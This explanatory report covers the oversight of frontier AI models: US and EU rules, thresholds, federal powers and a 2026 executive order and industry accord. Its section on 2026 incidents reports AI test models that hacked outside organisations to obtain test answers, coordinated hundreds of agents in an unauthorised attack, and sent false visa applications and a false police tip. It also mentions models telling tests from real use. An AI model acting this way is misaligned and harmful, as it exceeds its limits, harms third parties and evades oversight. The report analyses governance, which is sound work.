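# Who is responsible for overseeing frontier AI models and artificial general intelligence

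## What oversight of a frontier model involves and why existing regulators miss it

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments already regulate many uses of them, such as lending money or diagnosing illness. Far fewer have given a public body the job of overseeing the model itself and the power to act before it causes harm.

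*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) gives "model" the narrow meaning used here, which is the trained parameters (the numbers a computer adjusts during training) and the architecture that arranges them. An AI system is a model combined with components such as a chat window, memory, search tools and filters. The distinction matters because different firms often build the two, and a law that blurs it can put a duty on the wrong firm or on nobody.

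A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, from drafting a contract to operating a computer, whereas older AI tools did one thing, such as scoring loan applications. Many are also multimodal, meaning they handle several kinds of data, such as text, images and sound. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would go further, matching or exceeding humans across the full range of cognitive tasks. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, gives this usual definition, though people dispute what would count as AGI.

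### Six tasks

Oversight of a frontier model breaks down into six jobs.

1. Deciding who is covered. The EU's AI Act puts a model in its strictest class if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add other models by designation, as CeSIA's *National Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, explains.
2. Setting standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes frameworks for managing AI risk, which companies may follow or ignore.
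3. Obtaining information. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
4. Testing models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks.
5. Ordering a correction or halt. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can require a developer to fix one.
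6. Imposing penalties. Under the same Act a developer faces fines of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A body can hold some of these powers without the others. The British institute can find that a model is dangerous, but it cannot order the developer to withhold it. California can sue a large developer that breaks its own published safety plan, but it does not examine the model. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the state receives summaries of risk without the underlying test data, and that the law provides no independent way to verify what a company reports.

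### Why regulators of uses stop short of the model

Legislatures set up most regulators to oversee a particular sector or use, such as medicines, aircraft, banking or consumer fraud. Their rules apply to whoever uses a technology for a particular purpose. A model-based rule instead applies to the developer because of the model's own properties, regardless of how customers later use it.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) illustrates the two approaches with US state bills that never became law. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required safety plans from anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Texas's HB 1709 would have required impact assessments from companies whose AI influenced decisions about jobs, loans or insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer who merely advertised a vacancy on social media might have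 had to complete an assessment, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. Use-based rules can therefore place a heavy burden on companies that use AI without regulating the model itself.

The first reason existing regulators miss frontier models is that one model is used in thousands of products. An aviation authority can certify an autopilot, whose purpose is known, but it has no remit over a model that also writes legal letters and malware. Bengio and colleagues find that deployment across sectors makes it hard for developers and regulators to know everything a model is doing, and therefore to test it thoroughly before release. CeSIA contrasts this with self-driving cars, which mainly endanger people on the road, a risk traffic safety agencies already handle.

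Many product rules also take effect when something goes on sale, but a dangerous tendency in a model, such as a readiness to deceive, may form during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that by the time a bank or a school buys access, the problem is already in the model and the customer can do little to detect it. Companies also use some of their models for important internal work weeks or months before any sale. Kwon and Casper trace this gap to an assumption inherited from product law, that development ends before deployment begins and that the risk comes from outside use. By contrast, the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit their trial protocols before they test a medicine on people.

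To examine a frontier model, an agency would need staff who understood it and enough computing power to test it. Private companies have most of both. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, notes that industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024. The state had inside knowledge of the early internet because publicly funded institutions developed it, but private laboratories built large language models on their own. Kim adds that the companies do not fully understand their models' capabilities either, so a regulator cannot simply ask them what a model can do.

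National borders also limit what regulators can oversee. The United States produced 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 and China 24.2%, by the count Bengio and colleagues cite. A health ministry in Kenya can forbid Kenyan hospitals to use an American model, but it has no practical means of inspecting the training run, and if it makes heavy demands, the developer can stay out of the country.

### One model in a bank, a hospital and a laboratory

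Suppose a large American bank uses a frontier model to help assess business loans, a hospital uses the same model to suggest diagnoses, and the developer uses it to write code for the next model.

In April 2026, the federal supervisors who examine banks replaced their guidance on "model risk", the danger that a bank relies on a faulty calculation. The new guidance tells banks how to validate and monitor their models, including those they buy from vendors. But *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin in which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced the change, excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a loan officer's statistical credit score but not a frontier model used alongside it. Even where the guidance applies, supervisors will not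 criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI. Meanwhile, banks' other duties, such as fair lending, still apply, so examiners can review what a bank does with a frontier model's output, but the guidance does not direct them to examine how the developer trained the model.

At the hospital, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authority only if the tool is a medical device, which depends largely on its intended use. Software that supports a clinician's decision can fall outside the definition if the clinician can independently review and understand the recommendation, according to *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory. The FDA also eased enforcement in January 2026 for some software that recommends a single diagnosis to a clinician, the National Law Review reported.

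If the tool is a device, the FDA looks at the finished product. A discussion paper that the agency published in August 2026 proposes to evaluate the device as patients or doctors will use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The device maker would have to detect and respond to model updates, even though it may have no say in when they happen. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an option for a developer to file information about its model with the FDA. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission, but filing would be voluntary. The FDA has only put these ideas out for comment, and its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves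 open whether the approaches would need new legal powers.

The third setting, a developer's internal use of its own models, has no sector regulator. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, is an Anthropic model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) records that an early version was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Staff may also work with versions that lack the usual safeguards, and may connect them to code and computing clusters that customers cannot access.

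California's law requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. A six-week period of internal use can begin and end between two summaries. In Europe, a company must provide a detailed report on a model when it puts the model on the market. Kwon and Casper find that the main document for systems still in-house is the company's general safety framework.

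If training left a flaw in this model, the bank examiner, the FDA and California could detect it only indirectly, because none of them would be looking at the model itself. The examiner might notice a run of odd lending decisions, and the FDA a faulty device. California might learn of the flaw from a line in a quarterly summary, if the developer had noticed it.

### Drawing the line: compute, capability and money

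Any rule aimed at models or their developers needs a test for who falls under it. Most lawmakers have started with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, gives three reasons for this choice. Training compute closely tracks capability for a given type of model, officials can define and verify it fairly easily, and a high threshold spares small firms because they cannot afford to exceed it. Supporters treat compute as a stand-in for risk, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) envisages raising the threshold over time so that it still covers only a few systems.

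Training compute has become a worse measure of a model's capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computing power while it works on a question. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold, and they could not tell whether the full-size o1 crossed it. Training compute is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run halfway through, and a law has to specify whether those operations count. Two states with the same threshold could set different counting rules and so cover different models.

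A capability threshold applies a rule to models based directly on their dangerous abilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a threshold based on how well a model identifies software vulnerabilities, which could pick out models useful for cyberattacks. But somebody must test the model before anyone knows whether the rule applies, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to test too thoroughly. Bengio and colleagues also report that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests may miss a dangerous capability.

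The remaining option is to measure the company by its revenue or its spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour spending, and give the example of a rule covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Companies change more slowly than models, and their accounts are easier to read than training logs. Such a rule can also cover risks that aren't tied to a single model, such as careless vetting of staff. Revenue is a weaker guide than spending because a laboratory can have a very capable model before it has anything to sell.

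The measure lawmakers choose determines which models are regulated. A start-up with no revenue might spend $300 million to train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations that turns out to be excellent at breaking into networks. The European compute threshold would cover that model, but a 10^26 threshold, a $1 billion spending threshold or any revenue test would not. A capability threshold would cover it once someone had run the right test. Lawmakers can combine these measures, but a rule that requires a company to meet two of them at once covers fewer companies than either measure alone.

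### Is existing law enough?

Some people think model-level regulation is a mistake, or at least too early. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) recommends that Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It recommends relying instead on existing regulators with subject expertise and on industry-led standards. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* and calls for light-touch regulation.

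The case for relying on existing regulators is serious. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster used a language model, and a bank supervisor knows more about lending than an AI agency would. Nobody has a settled way to measure the properties that would make a model dangerous, so a new regulator might lock in the wrong tests. Bengio and colleagues accept that acting too early can entrench ineffective rules, but warn that waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed. They call this the "evidence dilemma".

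The usual reply is that laws on harm mostly apply after the harm has occurred, and that no American law sets a minimum safety standard beforehand. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that no statute requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. Delaney and colleagues support the first point for state laws. California and New York require companies to publish a plan and follow it, but set no minimum standard for its contents. The federal government can still intervene in an emergency. ARI (2026) reported in August that the administration was regularly preventing frontier releases, but on criteria it had not specified.

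Ball and Ramakrishnan see uncertainty about how dangerous these models are as a reason to regulate. They say the first job of regulation is to find out, which means getting information from developers while they still control the models. This answers the objection that regulation is premature better than a list of feared disasters does, because a disclosure requirement is easy to revise if the fears prove wrong.

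The existing regulators' own documents are also evidence against relying on them alone. In 2026 the bank supervisors excluded generative AI from their main guidance on models, and the FDA proposed to evaluate the device and rely on voluntary filings for the model. Both could go further, and they may be the right bodies to oversee AI in lending and medicine. But neither could oversee a developer's use of a model in its own research, because no loan or patient would give them jurisdiction.

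## The incidents of 2026: who was told and who could act

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models they or their contractors were testing had broken into other organisations' computers or, in Anthropic's case, sent false information to public bodies. No sector regulator covers such testing, and the companies largely decided for themselves whom to tell and when.

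### Break-ins during tests

Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models and datasets, detected an intruder in its systems in mid-July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the entire attack to an autonomous AI agent, which reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

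On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with some of the usual safeguards off, and they broke in to get the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company told Hugging Face on 20 July. By then Hugging Face had spent at least four days investigating an unknown attacker.

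An OpenAI team had seen the models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody escalated it, according to Casar (2026), a member of Congress citing OpenAI's report. About 1,200 agents eventually found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack, Mission Local reported. A duty to report near misses might have brought the problem to an authority in May, but only if OpenAI's staff had recognised what they were seeing.

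California's duty to report critical safety incidents did not apply to the hack, which "did not meet the threshold", according to an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services at a state hearing on 10 August. OpenAI and outside investigators made the details public instead. OpenAI itself decided to quarantine the unreleased model and hold back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, argue that the episode shows the need for stronger information-sharing requirements.

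OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review and stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, and identified three break-ins the next day. On 27 July it notified the three affected organisations and Irregular, the contractor whose test environments it had been using. It reached only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of real data.

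Notification within three days is quick, but the earliest break-in dated from April. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular over the test set-up. It added that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour. Casar objected that nobody outside the company could check this while Anthropic withheld the logs. Anthropic had said it was in talks with METR, an AI evaluation organisation, about an independent review that would include access to all the transcripts.

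It is less clear whether Anthropic told any government body. On 10 August, Casar asked Anthropic how often its internal models had acted outside their limits in the past year, and whether it had disclosed those events to a government body, an affected party or the public. Anthropic replied on 24 August without addressing the question, so he asked again on 2 September and set a deadline of 15 September. A member of Congress acting alone can publish such a letter but cannot compel an answer, because the power to issue subpoenas belongs to the committees.

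On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another organisation during testing, CBS News reported in *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Meta compared the case to those at other companies and said the model had exploited a flaw in an outside service. According to Moon (2026), in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, Meta blamed a mistake by its evaluation partner.

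Contractors were involved in both Anthropic's and Meta's incidents, and a reporting rule that applies only to developers could miss them. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case after a much larger search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the pattern as a failure in the supply chain for evaluations. Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before they run its unreleased models without safeguards, so for now a private contract sets the standard for this kind of testing.

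The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that none of the three companies' break-ins triggered California's law. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law.

### Twenty visa applications

On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the department's public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them, and an official said nobody had hacked its systems. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) also reports that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

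Anthropic had discovered these incidents in late September, so it waited at least a week before telling the State Department. The department had received the false applications but learned only from Anthropic's call that a model had written them. An agency may be unable to recognise an AI incident from its own records, even when it is the victim.

The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, responded by telling Anthropic to inform the affected bodies and the public, and to remedy any harm. They also announced that every AI company must immediately disclose incidents involving its models, and said this process was "not optional".

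The legal force of that statement is unclear. The task force cited a memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories, but Curi and colleagues found no explanation of how the government would penalise a company that stayed silent. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the White House accord six companies signed on 29 September created no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump described it as morally binding. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force plans to build a reporting system for the laboratories but discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

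### What existing federal powers allow

The government has legal powers that it could use against a developer. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed them for the Institute for Law and AI in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. They concluded that, without a new act of Congress, federal agencies could not set up a comprehensive system to track and license AI hardware and the training and release of frontier models. But they considered five sets of existing powers promising for parts of such a system.

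The **Defense Production Act**, which dates from the Korean War, gives the president powers to steer industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the government to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and is the closest existing power to a general duty to inform the government. The Biden administration relied on the act in 2023 when it ordered developers of powerful models to report on their training, security and safety test results. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and past administrations had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of defence industries. Congress also renews the act for limited terms, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025.

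Other parts of the act give the president broader powers in theory. The president can approve voluntary agreements between companies and give them a defence against antitrust suits, which could allow developers to share information about dangerous capabilities or agree to pause training. The president can also allocate scarce materials. An agency could use this power to reserve advanced chips for companies that met its safety conditions, but no administration has used it since the end of the Cold War. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used the act to speed up the production of masks and ventilators. Using it to hold back a model would be very different, and Bullock and colleagues think that is unlikely to happen.

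Emergency economic powers come mainly from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Once the president declares a national emergency, the government can investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national. It could require an American developer to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. But the emergency must originate wholly or substantially outside the United States, so the act is poorly suited to an American company's failed test in the United States. The act also exempts "informational materials", and *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* leaves open whether a model's trained parameters qualify.

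The government can use **procurement** to impose conditions on developers that sell to it. Courts generally uphold a president's conditions on federal contracts if they are reasonably closely related to economical and efficient purchasing. A contract clause could require an outside audit before the developer released any sufficiently large model, including models the government never bought. Bullock and colleagues think the government could even bar its contractors from dealing with developers that refused the conditions, a novel step that would probably survive in court. Without such a ban, a developer can avoid the conditions by giving up federal money. The president has less power to put similar conditions on grants, because Congress controls spending.

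Under **consumer protection** law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. FTC settlements in data security cases have required outside audits, and some have required a company to delete models built on illegally collected data. The FTC can also order companies to hand over confidential business information for an industry study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

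The FTC's study power looks especially relevant to the summer's events, because the agency could have used it to legally require Anthropic to answer some of Casar's questions. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force. But lawsuits proceed case by case, and the agency has little experience with national security. It would also be harder for the FTC to make a case against a developer when the victim was another company or a government department rather than a consumer.

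**Export controls** are the fastest of the five. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company exports listed software or data, and "export" includes showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States. It can also impose a licence requirement on a particular company immediately by letter, without asking for public comment. In August 2022 it used such a letter to restrict Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China and Russia.

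These controls generally do not apply to software its developer has published without restrictions, so a freely downloadable model can escape them. A ban on publication also raises free speech problems. In the 1990s, courts ruled that export rules against publishing encryption software unconstitutionally restrained speech. Bullock and colleagues think the case for restricting a model's parameters may be stronger, because parameters instruct a computer and no human can read them.

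### The June order against Fable 5

The government had already used the fastest of these powers before the summer's disclosures. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would have to disable both models for every customer to comply. The export rule therefore in effect took both models off the American market as well.

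*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a commentary on a draft federal bill called the Great American AI Act, attributes the decision to concern about the models' hacking ability and calls the result a de facto licensing regime. Bullock writes that the government was apparently caught by surprise and relied on existing powers not designed for frontier AI, some of which may be open to legal challenge. He also writes that Anthropic received no due process, meaning it had no chance to contest the decision under known rules.

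The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access began to return the next day, after an 18-day suspension.

The order is the best evidence that the US government can stop a frontier model. Bullock accepts that the order may have been justified, depending on how serious the vulnerability was. A government facing an urgent threat might reasonably prefer a blunt order to months of rule-making.

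But the order also cut off American customers, although export law concerns foreign access. The same power might not have stopped an internal test run entirely by American staff, even one that led to a break-in at another company. Bullock's larger worry is that officials will keep handling such risks case by case, at their own discretion, until Congress gives an agency the staff, powers and procedures to do it properly.

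## Washington's voluntary system: CAISI, the June order and the September accord

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the export order against Fable 5, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. In September, six companies signed a White House pledge to police themselves. The executive branch's routine oversight of frontier models rests largely on these two documents, and developers can decline to follow either without breaking the law.

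### CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal government's specialist evaluator of advanced AI. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from its name. He told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and made it the industry's main point of contact in government.

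The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier systems for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. AGORA's archive entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) classes the plan as applying mainly to government rather than the private sector. CAISI was therefore instructed to test models that no company was required to hand over.

CAISI relies on agreements with developers for access to unreleased models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, though no law required them to. It does not need permission to test models that anyone can download, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

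Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million in 2024, a small fraction of what a developer spends on one leading system. For some risks, the institute borrows expertise from elsewhere in government, such as the Energy Department's laboratories for nuclear questions. No statute lets CAISI demand a model, order a developer to fix one or fine anybody, though several bills in Congress would give it legal powers.

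### The order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign the order at a ceremony on 21 May. The White House postponed the ceremony over concerns that the order could hinder American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, and Trump signed the order privately twelve days later. By then the government's early-access period had shrunk from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

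Most of Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defence of computer systems. Oversight of the models themselves takes up one section. The main assignments are these:

| Body | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Help to build a classified test of models' hacking ability; its director decides which models count as "covered" | 1 August |
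| Treasury | Form a clearinghouse for software flaws, with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA | 2 July |
| CISA, in Homeland Security | Issue directives to civilian agencies; help hospitals, small banks and utilities get defensive tools | 2 July |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA together | Design a voluntary review framework with developers | 1 August |
| Commerce, through NIST | Advise on the test and the framework | 1 August |
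| Office of Management and Budget | Look for grant money for detecting software flaws with AI | 2 July |
| Office of Personnel Management | Widen the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | 1 August |
| Attorney General | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to hack | None |

The NSA, the electronic intelligence agency, has the most important job. Its director decides when a model's hacking skill is high enough to make it a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA. Capability thresholds can give developers a reason not to test their own models thoroughly, but this one reduces that incentive because the government runs the test.

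The test measures only hacking ability. A model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order, even though biological weapons are among the risks the government has told CAISI to examine. Because the benchmark is secret, a developer has to ask whether the order covers its model.

Treasury's clearinghouse handles the software flaws that capable models find. If several companies use a model like Claude Mythos Preview to search the same widely used software, they may report hundreds of flaws at once, many of them duplicates or false alarms. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate these searches, confirm which flaws are real and decide which patches should go out first. That could be very useful to a rural hospital with two IT staff. Companies join voluntarily, and the clearinghouse gives Treasury no supervisory role over model developers.

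The instruction to prosecutors has a similar limit. It prioritizes cases against people who use AI to break into computers, so it fits the summer's test incidents poorly. The developers attributed those break-ins to their models' own actions and to badly configured tests.

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. The clause limits only what officials can do under that section. It leaves other laws unchanged, and Commerce used one of them against Anthropic less than two weeks later.

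Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but says it creates significant institutional architecture. It also describes the order as the Trump administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. Once agencies have a secret benchmark, a review period and staff to run both, Congress or a later president could make the process compulsory with relatively few changes.

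### One model's path through the review

Suppose a developer is training a model that looks unusually good at finding software flaws. The developer hopes to give it to a few outside companies on 1 November and to the public later.

The developer first asks the government whether the model is covered, which it can do during training. Officials run the classified benchmark, and the NSA's director decides. If the model scores below the threshold, the order offers no further review, and the developer can release the model at any time.

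If the model scores above the threshold, the developer can give the government access under the order for up to 30 days before 1 November. Protections for the company's secrets include rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider leaks. The government also helps choose the "trusted partners" that will use the model next, perhaps an electricity company or the maker of an operating system.

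Short accounts of the order often blur the timing. Taft describes a review before public release, and Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes 30 days of access for the government and certain infrastructure operators. In the White House text, the 30 days run before release to the trusted partners, whose own early access follows and has no fixed length. In this example, the public might not get the model until December or January if the partners needed that long to fix what they found.

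The order does not specify what happens if the tests go badly. Officials can tell the developer what they found and ask it to wait. If the developer refuses, they have to rely on some other power, such as export controls. A developer that thinks the NSA has made a mistake also has little recourse, because the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court.

In practice, a developer may find it hard to refuse. The export order against Anthropic showed every other laboratory that the government was prepared to act suddenly, and a company might prefer a month of private testing to the risk of a public order that cut off its customers overnight. ARI also reported in August that the administration was regularly preventing frontier releases, which suggests that the process has been less voluntary than its text provides.

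Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the government had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by early October, and that the Commerce Department manages the process. Under the order, however, Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead while Commerce advises. Commerce's larger role makes practical sense because it already had CAISI's testers and agreements with companies, but anyone who read only the order would go to the wrong department to ask who was responsible.

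The 30 days count back from a planned release to partners, so there may be no date to count from if a developer keeps a model in-house, for example to write code for its successor. The developer could still ask for a decision on a model under development, but nothing in the timetable would prompt it to.

### The framework nobody outside could read

The order only outlined the review and left the details to the framework, which agencies had to design by 1 August, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) explains. The administration kept the completed framework confidential.

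On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), signed by 28 organisations, asked the president to publish the framework. The signatories included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left, and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the free-market right. These groups disagree about how much regulation AI needs, but they agreed that the government had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operation, except for any portions it had a legitimate reason to withhold.

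The letter argues in part that early access to a model gives the government the ability to deny or restrict access for everyone else. Without the criteria, the public cannot tell whether officials held a model back because it could attack power stations or because its developer had displeased the White House. The second reason is plausible when a single administration is negotiating with the same few companies over contracts, export rules and new legislation.

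The letter also raises a concern about competition. If only the largest companies have the framework, smaller laboratories and open-source developers cannot prepare for a review, and the large companies gain an advantage from helping to design the framework. The more immediate problem is that members of Congress were drafting laws on frontier AI without full access to the system those laws might replace or make permanent.

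The government has a good reason to keep the contents of the tests secret. A developer that knew the benchmark's questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a list of the hacking techniques that worry the NSA would interest hostile governments. Neither risk justifies withholding how long a review normally takes, which official makes the final decision or what a developer can do if it disagrees. Banks, for example, know the procedure for an examination but not which loans the examiner will review.

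### The September accord

The 29 September accord is broader than the June order, extending to training, internal controls and corporate boards, but it gives the government less to do.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump called the agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The commitments themselves are titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

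Researchers generally use "super intelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but the administration uses it for all AI. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order borrows the existing statutory definition of AI, which is broad enough to include software that recommends films. Statutes, existing regulations and old contracts keep the original wording. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose legislation with a federal definition of the new term.

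Trump explained the rebrand by saying that the technology is "not artificial, it's super" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Giella found in December that some agencies were still writing "AI". The accord, then, is about the frontier models that companies are building and selling now. Its title does not mean that anyone has built a superhuman machine, and the signatories set no special rules for one.

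The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to establish four layers of control. Mascellino lists them:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from getting into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
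3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This design is sensible and addresses failures like OpenAI's in May, when nobody escalated an early warning. On the day of the accord, the New York Times also reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The second layer would have made someone responsible for following up such a warning, and the fourth would have given that person a way to bypass executives who did not want to hear it.

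But an auditor's findings go no further than the board, and none of the four layers sends them to CAISI or any other public body. A board committee could learn that the controls on a model did not work, decide to continue while engineers looked for a fix, and still comply with the accord without telling the government. The task force's October demand that companies disclose incidents would help only after something had gone wrong.

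The committee's independence will also vary. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors. An independent director at such a company can ask awkward questions but is unlikely to stop a product the founder is determined to release.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The accord says its measures may eventually make sense as laws or regulations. Basu describes it as formalising industry self-regulation. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was fairly positive. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed a path to a self-regulatory standard but thought other questions about governing frontier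 AI remained unanswered.

The September accord set no deadlines. On 3 December officials met the companies and announced some. SpaceX now represents xAI in the accord. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how and when it will introduce its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

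The board deadline is softer, since the companies "will aim to have" an independent committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

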